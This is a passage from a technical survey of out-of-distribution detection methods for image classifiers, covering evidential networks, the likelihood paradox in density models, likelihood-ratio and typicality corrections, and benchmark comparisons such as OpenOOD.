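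Raina and Schmah also measured the distance from an input's logits to those of its nearest training examples. With 500 training digits and handwritten characters from other alphabets as the OOD data, the Bayesian version of this score did worse than the ordinary one, with an AUROC of 0.883 compared with 0.991.

On CIFAR-10, they used 5,000 images and started both kinds of network from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The Bayesian advantage was now much smaller.

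| OOD data | Ordinary entropy | Bayesian entropy | Mutual information | Ordinary maximum logit | Bayesian maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.790 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.827 | 0.834 | 0.784 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Textures | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.564 | 0.953 | 0.976 |

Mutual information, which is supposed to isolate epistemic uncertainty, did worse than the ordinary network's entropy on all three datasets and was barely better than chance on Textures. The best score was the maximum of the sampled networks' averaged logits, so most of the benefit came from averaging many networks. Deep ensembles also average networks, but the study compared the Bayesian scores only with those of single networks.

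### Evidential networks

Evidential networks are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty without sampling. An evidential network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities, rather than a single set. Malinin and Gales, and separately Sensoy and colleagues, proposed such networks in 2018.

The network computes a non-negative amount of evidence for each of K classes and adds 1 to each amount, which gives the parameters α₁, …, α_K. Their sum is α₀. The expected probability of class k is α_k/α₀. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty is K/α₀, which is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence grows. With three classes, the outputs might be as follows.

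| Parameters | Expected probabilities | Epistemic uncertainty | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | Unfamiliar input |
| (100, 100, 100) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 | Familiar but ambiguous input |
| (28, 1, 1) | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.10 | Familiar and clear input |

An ordinary classifier would give the same output in the first two cases. An evidential network can distinguish them in a single pass, which takes much less computation than an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout.

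The correct amount of evidence is hard to learn because the training data label only the class. The loss −ln(α_y/α₀), where y is the correct class, depends only on the expected probability, so multiplying every Dirichlet parameter by ten changes the predicted uncertainty but not the loss. Other losses average the error over the whole Dirichlet distribution. This average is lowest when the distribution has no spread, so the network can reduce its loss by increasing the evidence without limit. Designers therefore add a penalty on evidence, and the resulting uncertainty depends on the penalty's strength.

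Suppose a blurry image appears repeatedly in the training data, labelled "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. The average loss is the same for ten examples as for ten thousand, and if the penalty also applies per example, so is the best value of α₀. But epistemic uncertainty should be much lower with ten thousand examples. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made a general version of this criticism in 2022, showing that such losses do not reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

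The score can still rank some novel inputs correctly, but the loss on familiar data doesn't penalise high evidence elsewhere. In a ReLU network whose evidence increases with its logits, the inputs farthest from the training data can appear the most familiar, as they can with the maximum logit score. To address this, Malinin and Gales also trained the network to output a flat distribution for OOD examples. Its behaviour on other novel inputs then depends on how closely they resemble those examples.

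## Density models

Most of the methods so far start from a network that predicts labels. A density model instead estimates the probability density p(x) of the inputs from the training data, without needing labels. The novelty score is −ln p(x), so inputs with a lower density get a higher score. Christopher Bishop proposed this use of density models in 1994. However, many density models of images give their highest densities to images that look nothing like the training images, even though the score seems to measure directly whether an input is unlike the training data.

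### How models compute a likelihood

A density is probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed 1. Researchers usually call the density p(x) of an input x its likelihood. Training adjusts the model to raise the average ln p(x) over the training data, and the main kinds of model calculate ln p(x) in different ways.

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, predict each pixel value from the ones before it. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of these predictions:

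ln p(x) = Σ ln p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1}).

Normalising flows, such as Glow, use an invertible network f to turn an image x into a vector z of the same size, which should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Then

ln p(x) = ln p_z(f(x)) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|.

The second part, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches the space around x. If f(x) = 2x in one dimension, the density at x = 0 is 0.399 (the Gaussian density at f(0) = 0) times 2, or 0.798.

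A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a distribution q(z | x) over codes. The exact likelihood would require an average over all possible codes, so the model computes a lower bound:

ln p(x) ≥ E_q[ln p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and here measures how much the distribution of codes for the input differs from the prior distribution of codes.

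Diffusion models have a similar bound, which adds up denoising errors over many noise levels. Continuous versions can also compute the likelihood as flows do, by following the input along a path to pure noise and summing the changes in volume. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applies this second method to recordings of brain activity.

### Higher likelihood for house numbers

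In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood it assigned to the house numbers in SVHN. They repeated the test with Fashion-MNIST's clothing as the training data and MNIST's digits as the novel data. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

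| Training data | Training images | New images of the same kind | Novel images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A small colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap between 3.464 and 2.389 bits per pixel value amounts to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for the house numbers in SVHN, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. PixelCNN and a VAE gave the same ordering. SVHN also had a higher likelihood than the familiar data when Glow was trained on CelebA's faces or on ImageNet.

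The effect depends on direction, since Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models or stopping training early made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

Researchers call this the likelihood paradox. It may be less common outside images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on why it rarely appears in tabular data.

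### Low variance and low entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused SVHN's higher likelihoods. In Glow, the SVHN house numbers had slightly lower densities than the photographs after conversion to z, as they should, but their volume terms were higher by more than enough to outweigh this. The researchers then built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

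They then approximated ln p(x) by a quadratic around the average image, which is similar for the two datasets. If c_j is the second derivative of ln p for pixel value j, the average log-likelihood of the novel images minus that of the familiar ones is about

½ Σ c_j (novel variance_j − familiar variance_j).

In the constant-volume version of Glow, the density decreases with distance from the average image, so each c_j is negative. SVHN also has lower variance than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels (in red, 49.6 compared with 61.9, summed over the pixels), so the difference in variance, SVHN minus CIFAR-10, is negative too. Multiplying the two gives a positive number, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's exact weights. It also predicts that making an image greyer raises its likelihood, and this happened with both datasets. The derivation covers only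 constant-volume flows near the average image, so it explains the ordinary version of Glow less directly.

Even the true ID density can assign higher likelihood to OOD images than to ID images. Suppose ID images have 1,000 independent Gaussian pixels with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD images differ only in having pixel variance 0.25. Under the ID density, each pixel contributes −x²/2 plus a constant to the log-likelihood. The −x²/2 terms sum to an average of −500 for ID images and −125 for OOD images. The constants are the same for both, so OOD images score 375 nats higher on average.

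A general identity shows when this happens. For a density p, let the entropy H(p) be the average of −ln p(x) over samples from p. If p is the ID density and q the OOD density, then

average of ln p on OOD inputs − average of ln p on ID inputs = H(p) − H(q) − KL(q ‖ p).

A detector needs the KL divergence, which measures the difference between the distributions. The entropies measure only how spread out each distribution is. In the example, the entropy difference is 693 nats and the divergence is 318, leaving the same 375 nats in the wrong direction. The identity closely resembles Javid and colleagues' decomposition of reconstruction error, where a difference in how hard the inputs are to denoise can outweigh the mismatch between two ideal denoisers.

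### Complexity and local pixel patterns

Another explanation is that density models assign higher likelihood to images with less detail. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, took images of random noise and replaced blocks of pixels with their averages. As the blocks grew from single pixels to the whole image, the images' likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose step by step. The averaging made the images simpler but no more like the training photographs.

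They then measured each image's complexity by the size of its compressed file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 across a range of datasets. A file compressor that had never learned from CIFAR-10 would therefore have ranked the images in almost the same order as the density models did.

This correlation makes sense if most of the likelihood comes from local patterns. In a PixelCNN, for example, many of the predictions concern whether the next pixel will resemble its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in all kinds of photographs, so a model that learns this from animals can also predict the smooth background of a house number. Suppose that knowing the subject of a picture adds 100 bits to its log-likelihood. A difference in smoothness that adds 0.1 bits per dimension adds 307 bits over the whole image, which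 is enough to outweigh the effect of the subject.

Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that the structure of flows encourages them to learn correlations between pixels rather than the content of an image. Diffusion models have a related weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects the parts of the likelihood bound that come from low noise levels, where the model has to restore fine detail.

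### The typical set

A point can also have a high density and still be one that the distribution almost never produces. Consider a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions. Its log density is

ln p(x) = −500 ln(2π) − ½‖x‖².

At the centre, the log density is −919. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it averages 1,000 and the log density is around −1,419. The centre's log density is 500 nats higher than a typical sample's. Yet nearly all samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre, and the chance that a sample falls within 25 of it is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

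A Gaussian's density falls with distance from its centre, but in high dimensions the available volume grows so quickly that almost all the probability lies in a thin shell around the centre, called the typical set. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 2^1,000.

In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed that the house numbers lie in a similar region of high density outside the typical set. Their evidence was that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images resembling house numbers. Likewise, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tested on a Fashion-MNIST model, but the model never generated one. They acknowledged that Choi and colleagues had considered the same explanation and decided typicality was not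 crucial.

These explanations are compatible. In the example with lower-variance pixels, the OOD images have lower variance and entropy than the ID images, and they also lie inside the shell, about 15.8 from the centre.

### Why density depends on the coordinates

Even in one dimension, a density depends on how one chooses to record the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, base their argument on the rule for changing variables. If f is an invertible function and z = f(x), then in one dimension

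p_z(z) = p_x(x) / |f′(x)|.

Where f spreads points apart, the density falls, and where it squeezes them together, the density rises. Suppose a camera records the brightness x of each scene on a scale from 0 to 1, and x has density 2x, so brighter scenes are more common. Someone else might store x² or x³ instead. Either can be converted back to x, so all three versions contain the same information, but their densities are quite different.

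| Brightness x | Density using x | Density using x² | Density using x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

With a perfect density model for each version, the darkest scene looks the most novel in the first, all scenes look equally normal in the second, and the brightest scene looks the most novel in the third.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether a point is an anomaly should not depend on an invertible change in how the data are recorded. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a change of coordinates can give the points almost any ranking by density. It can also make the density uniform, so that every point also passes a typicality test. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

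They also give an example with ordinary pixel colours. Most pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colours with sides of length 10. About one in a thousand is white, but the whites occupy a cube with sides of length 1. The blacks have about a thousand times the probability spread over a thousand times the volume, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. Most people looking at the picture would pick out the white dots as anomalies. A density score instead flags only a rare dark grey with a density of 0.0001. (The paper prints the weight of the whites as 1001⁻³, but its densities match only if the weight is 1/1001.)

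Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely choose coordinates to confuse a detector, but nobody chose pixel values to suit novelty detection either. Le Lan and Dinh also assume that the true density is positive everywhere, which a concurrent paper they discuss rejects. If house numbers can never occur in the ID distribution, their true density is zero in any coordinates, and the high likelihoods must come from errors in the model. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. It does, but the density can still be extremely small, so their argument doesn't rule out model error as a major cause of the SVHN result.

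### Likelihood ratios against a background model

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem with coordinates, because a change of variables divides both by the same factor. The second density represents what novel inputs might look like, and it is hard to choose. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out that several corrections amount to such a ratio, with a stand-in for the unknown OOD distribution. Plain density is the special case where the stand-in is uniform.

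Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed their version of the likelihood ratio while studying how to identify bacteria from DNA. A classifier for known bacteria will often encounter new ones, since an estimated 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences belong to unknown kinds. Plain likelihood detected new bacteria poorly, with an AUROC of 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies from 16.5% to 75% between bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether the sequence contains familiar patterns.

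To cancel such effects, they train a second model, p₀, on corrupted training data, in which they typically replace 10% to 20% of the letters or pixels at random. This should destroy the distinctive patterns but leave the general background. The likelihood-ratio score is

s(x) = ln p₀(x) − ln p(x).

Suppose the main model gives a picture of a shirt a log-likelihood of −1,000, with −900 from the background and −100 from the shirt. The background model gives the same parts −900 and −160, so the score, which is the background model's log-likelihood minus the main model's, is −60. A handwritten digit has a simpler background, and the main model gives it −400 for the background and −150 for the digit. Its total of −550 is much higher than the shirt's. But the background model gives it −400 and −155, so its score is −5, which is higher than the shirt's and correctly marks the digit as more novel.

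With clothing as the familiar data and digits as the novel data, this correction raised the AUROC from about 0.09 to above 0.99. It assumes that both models predict the background equally well and that the corruption removes only the distinctive part. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption using a separate set of OOD examples, though they say simulated examples can also be used.

*Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio is not guaranteed to help. Compared with plain likelihood, it widens the average gap in the right direction only if

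average of ln p₀ on OOD inputs > average of ln p₀ on ID inputs.

This holds when the novel inputs have simpler backgrounds, as digits do compared with clothing. When the novel inputs are more complex, plain likelihood already tends to rank them correctly, and the ratio narrows the gap between their scores and those of familiar inputs.

### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the background model, so they don't have to train one. If L(x) is the size of the compressed image in bits per dimension, their score is

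S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x),

where D is the number of pixel values. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the trained model and 4.5 as a compressed file, giving a score of −1.0. If a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6, its score is −0.2, so it now looks more novel. A score above zero means that the general-purpose compressor describes the image better than the trained model does.

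The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction.

| Test data | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
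| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes the worst failures but helps much less when novel images resemble familiar ones. PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, is close to chance on CIFAR-100, and the correction makes it worse on TinyImageNet.

Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the ID sample, so even new CIFAR-10 images score as somewhat novel under Glow, with an AUROC of 0.618 (last row). Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect the difference between training images and any new images.

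The method assumes that a compressor is a reasonable substitute for a model of the novelties that might occur. For diffusion models, *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* proposes a similar complexity-corrected ratio and reports results comparable to those of the best detectors based on generative models at the time.

### Typicality tests

If novel inputs can have unusually high likelihoods, a detector can flag both extremes. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues does this for a batch of M inputs by computing

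s = |(1/M) Σ −ln p(x_m) − H|,

where H is the model's entropy, which they estimate as the average of −ln p over the training data. For a single input from the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the score simplifies to ½|‖x‖² − 1,000|. It is 500 at the centre, whereas −ln p has a standard deviation of only about 22 among real samples, so the test easily rejects the centre.

The likelihoods of ID and OOD images often overlap. Averaging over a batch reduces random variation, so a small difference in the mean becomes easier to detect. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged.

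| Model and training data | Test data | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 images | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test depends on every input in a batch coming from the same source, so it suits a batch of scans from a new hospital better than a single unfamiliar object on a road. It also fails when familiar and novel inputs have the same average likelihood. PixelCNN gave letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, so even batches of 25 didn't help. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150. When Glow was trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the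 entropy estimate than that of new faces, so no threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR-10 images and accept the faces.

Li and colleagues add that what counts as typical depends on the quantity one measures. The Gaussian test measures the length of x, but one could equally measure the average of its coordinates. The centre looks typical by this second measure, since its average is zero, the expected value. The point (1, 1, …, 1) has a length of √1,000 and passes the first test, but its average of 1 is more than 30 standard deviations from the expected value.

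### Using several statistics

One way to reduce this dependence is to check several quantities together. Density of states estimation (DoSE), from a 2021 paper by Morningstar and colleagues, computes a few statistics T₁(x), …, T_k(x) from a generative model and learns their joint distribution q on ID data. Its novelty score is

s(x) = −ln q(T₁(x), …, T_k(x)).

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* uses three statistics: the log-likelihood, the log density of z, and the volume term. The log-likelihood is the sum of the other two, so the benefit comes from examining those two separately. Suppose that for familiar inputs the log density of z is about −4,000 nats and the volume term is about 6,000, each with a standard deviation of 50. A novel input with −4,300 and 6,300 has the usual total of 2,000, but each term is six standard deviations from its usual value.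 The house-number images differed from CIFAR-10 in this way, with lower densities for z and higher volume terms. DoSE still depends on novelty affecting at least one of the chosen statistics.

Choi and colleagues proposed scoring inputs with an ensemble of generative models. Their score, based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), is the average log-likelihood across the ensemble minus the variance, so an input looks more novel when the models disagree on it. This requires training several models, and Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the reported performance.

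*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that these corrections reduce a model to one or a few numbers. It uses probabilistic circuits, which build a complex distribution by adding and multiplying simpler ones, and keeps the likelihood at every node. Like the typicality test, its method works on batches rather than single inputs.

### When a worse density model detects better

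Li and colleagues show with a simple example that a density model can get worse at detecting OOD data as it fits the ID data better. Their ID data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and their OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The density model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ, so its novelty score ranks inputs by their distance from μ.

The best fit to the ID data is μ = 0. The table below gives the AUROC for this and other values of μ, and also covers a case where the novel data lie on the other side, around −2.

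| Mean of the density model | Novel data around 2 | Novel data around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect fit) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Very far below 0 | 0.921 | 0.079 |

Moving the mean down improves detection of novelties around 2 because the score then rises steadily from left to right, as the ratio of the two densities does. The last row's model is useless as a description of the ID data but has the best possible AUROC for this task. But the second column shows that a developer who guesses the wrong direction gets a detector that is worse than chance, while the perfect fit does equally well on both sides.

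Real models show the same conflict. The Mahalanobis score, which amounts to a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the features, detected ImageNet-OOD better with a less accurate covariance matrix. Li and colleagues also trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA and tested them with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on new faces detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point, flows with higher likelihoods on faces had lower AUROCs.

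A density model may also fit details that don't matter for the task. In another of their examples, the ID data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with cats and dogs equally common overall. A model that learns the frequency of every breed gives each breed of cat 100 times the probability of a breed of dog. An ordinary dog then looks far more novel than an ordinary cat, which doesn't help if the goal is to detect other animals. A less detailed model that only represents the categories "cat" and "dog" would suit that goal better.

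Modern diffusion models have these problems too. Li and colleagues tested novelty detection with a Diffusion Transformer, a large image generator trained on ImageNet, using its diffusion loss as an approximate bound on the likelihood. The method did reasonably well on the species photographs of iNaturalist but failed badly on the Textures dataset. The model could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

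### Newer scores from generative models

Recent methods keep the generative model but measure something other than its likelihood. EigenScore, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, uses the posterior covariance in a diffusion model. Many clean images could explain a noisy one, and the posterior covariance describes how much those candidates vary. If y is the noisy image, σ² the variance of the noise and D the ideal denoiser, then

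Cov(x | y) = σ² ∂D(y)/∂y.

The uncertainty about the clean image is therefore proportional to how strongly the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input.

In the earlier example, normal values are −1 and +1, equally common, and σ² = 1, so the posterior variance is 1 − tanh²(y). It reaches its maximum of 1 at y = 0, halfway between the groups, and is 0.42 at y = 1. If high variance counts as novel, the score detects inputs in the gap. But at y = 3, beyond both groups, the variance is only 0.01, because the model assigns almost all the probability to +1. A novel input there would look more normal than the real data, so a detector based on posterior covariance may need a second score. DUO, which outperformed EigenScore in Javid and colleagues' tests, adds reconstruction error to a similar measure of sensitivity.

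For flows, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* treats the problem as one of entropy. The identity for average likelihoods implies that novel inputs get higher likelihoods on average whenever the entropy difference H(p) − H(q) exceeds the divergence between the distributions. A correction must therefore reduce the influence of the entropy difference without also removing that of the divergence.

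*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests the noise vector instead. A continuous flow learns to turn Gaussian noise into ID images. Running it backwards turns each image into a noise vector z, and for a familiar image the coordinates of z should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Each image supplies thousands of coordinates, so a goodness-of-fit test can check whether a single image's coordinates match that distribution.

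This can reveal more than the density of z. Suppose a novel image gives a vector of 1,000 coordinates, half of them +1 and half −1. Its length is exactly √1,000, so its density is typical of a Gaussian sample. But a Gaussian sample would have only about 16% of its coordinates at or below −1, not 50%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of fit, measures the largest such gap. Here the gap is 0.34, and with 1,000 coordinates, anything above about 0.043 is significant at the 5% level.

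A test that measures only the overall spread of the coordinates can still miss patterns in their order. If the coordinates of z come in equal adjacent pairs, their values may closely follow a Gaussian, but they aren't independent. The result also depends on which flow the training finds. Le Lan and Dinh's proof that one can swap a normal point and an anomaly without changing the distribution applies to Gaussian noise too. Two flows could therefore model the ID data equally well but assign unusual noise to different images.

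## Comparisons of the methods on benchmarks

Many of the results so far come from researchers who compared their own method with a few others on datasets they chose. A benchmark fixes these choices in advance. It pairs a classifier trained on one ID dataset with several OOD datasets that share no classes with the ID dataset, and every detector scores the same images. Each detector gets an AUROC for each OOD dataset, and usually one average across the near-OOD datasets and another across the far-OOD datasets.

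### OpenOOD

The best-known benchmark is *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which collected over 30 methods in one codebase. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 40 methods and four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and its subset ImageNet-200. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

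ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which other classes are near them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the OOD datasets used with ImageNet into near and far groups by how well detectors performed on them. The near group contains SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The gap between near and far results on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the datasets were grouped.

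The table gives AUROCs for seven scores, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. ASH, a method related to ReAct, removes some activations and rescales the rest.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
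| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |

ASH is the worst of the seven methods on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. On near OOD, nearest neighbours has the highest AUROC for CIFAR-10 but is below the plain softmax score for ImageNet. The only pattern that holds in every row is that AUROC is higher on far OOD than on near OOD.

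Zhang and colleagues left density models and other generative methods out of these results because they need specialised networks, had not been shown to work at ImageNet's scale and were generally less competitive. The main results also include no deep ensembles, Bayesian approximations or autoencoders, so OpenOOD mostly compares different ways of scoring an ordinary classifier.

Changing the classifier can matter as much as changing the score. ASH and ReAct, the two best scores for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, did much worse on vision transformers. The transformers were about five percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than the ResNet-50, but no better overall at OOD detection. Training the ResNet-50 with AugMix, which adds randomly distorted copies of the training images, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822. Replacing the softmax score with ASH gave a smaller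 gain.

Special training methods did best on the small datasets but not on the large ones. LogitNorm, which changes the training loss, reached 0.923 on near-OOD detection for CIFAR-10, but its 0.746 on ImageNet was lower than the result from the softmax score.

### Rankings that change with the dataset

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, found that no method was consistently best. They trained ResNet-34 networks on three ID datasets, formed 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and used no OOD data for tuning. They then repeated the experiment with only 10% of the training images.

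| Comparison by AUROC | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats the softmax score | 14 of 16 pairs | 13 of 16 pairs |
| Mahalanobis beats the softmax score | 14 of 16 pairs | 7 of 16 pairs |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 pairs | 3 of 16 pairs |

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis score's decline to its covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. With 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and 10% of CIFAR-10's training set is only 5,000 images. When they tuned both methods on OOD examples, the reversal was weaker but remained. With this tuning, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11 pairs using all the training data and on 6 using a tenth of it.

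Two artificial datasets show that neither distance nor confidence is always the better novelty score. In both, a straight line perfectly separates two classes of points on a plane. In one dataset, the novel points are far from both the line and all the training data. The classifier is more confident about them than about any familiar point, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1.

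In the other dataset, the novel points are close to the line, and a few stray training points are close to them. Low confidence now identifies every novel point, giving an AUROC of 1. The distance score's AUROC falls to 0.325 because the stray points reduce the novel points' distance from the training data. To choose between the two scores, a developer would need to know where novel inputs are likely to fall.

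### Matching the score to the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) looked for a pattern in these changing rankings in a larger comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They also varied the training method and trained each combination of network and method with five random seeds.

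They measured how far each of the six OOD datasets was from the ID data in the features of CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the datasets into near, mid and far groups. The house-number dataset, for example, was mid for CIFAR-10 but far for TinyImageNet.

These comparisons measured performance by the risk of accepting wrong answers. Suppose a detector ranks four predictions from most to least trusted, and only the third is wrong. As a system accepts the top one, two, three and then all four, the error rates among accepted predictions are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4. Their average, 0.146, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). A newer version, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of predictions instead, which gives 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/4, with an average of 0.125. Lower is better for both. If the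 wrong prediction were the most trusted, AURC would rise to 0.521 and AUGRC to 0.25, so AURC penalises highly trusted errors more heavily.

For OOD detection, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the ID images that the classifier labeled correctly, so accepting a novel image was the only possible failure. AUGRC and AUROC therefore give the same ranking of detectors on any one test set. They used statistical tests on the rankings to find groups of scores that they could not distinguish from the best. The table lists the scores that appeared most often in these groups.

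| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors on ID images | Scores based on softmax | Scores based on softmax |
| Near OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Reconstruction error of features |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | ViM, its residual alone, pNML |

CTM measures the angle between an image's features and the average features of each class. fDBD estimates how far the features are from the classifier's decision boundaries, and NNGuide adjusts the energy score according to the image's similarity to nearby training examples. pNML measures how easily a refitted last layer could give the image any label.

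Reconstruction error did well here when computed on features. The winning version uses kernel PCA, which transforms the features nonlinearly before applying PCA. So although reconstruction error has performed poorly on pixels, it may still work as a score on useful features extracted by a pretrained network.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect which scores perform best to neural collapse. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class tend to gather tightly around their average, and the averages tend to line up with the last layer's weights. The measured mismatch between averages and weights was 0.03 to 0.13 for the VGG-13 networks and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. Scores that compare an image with a class average or a decision boundary did better when collapse was strong. Networks with similar collapse also had similar rankings of scores, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70,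 but this doesn't prove that collapse causes the rankings. The transformers were pretrained and the VGG-13 networks were not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

They then tried to use eight measurements of collapse to choose scores for a new network, without using OOD data. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 networks shortlisted about 8 of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18. The performance gap between the best shortlisted score and the best of all 22 was 55% smaller on near OOD, and 80% smaller on far OOD, than the gap from always using CTM, the best single choice.

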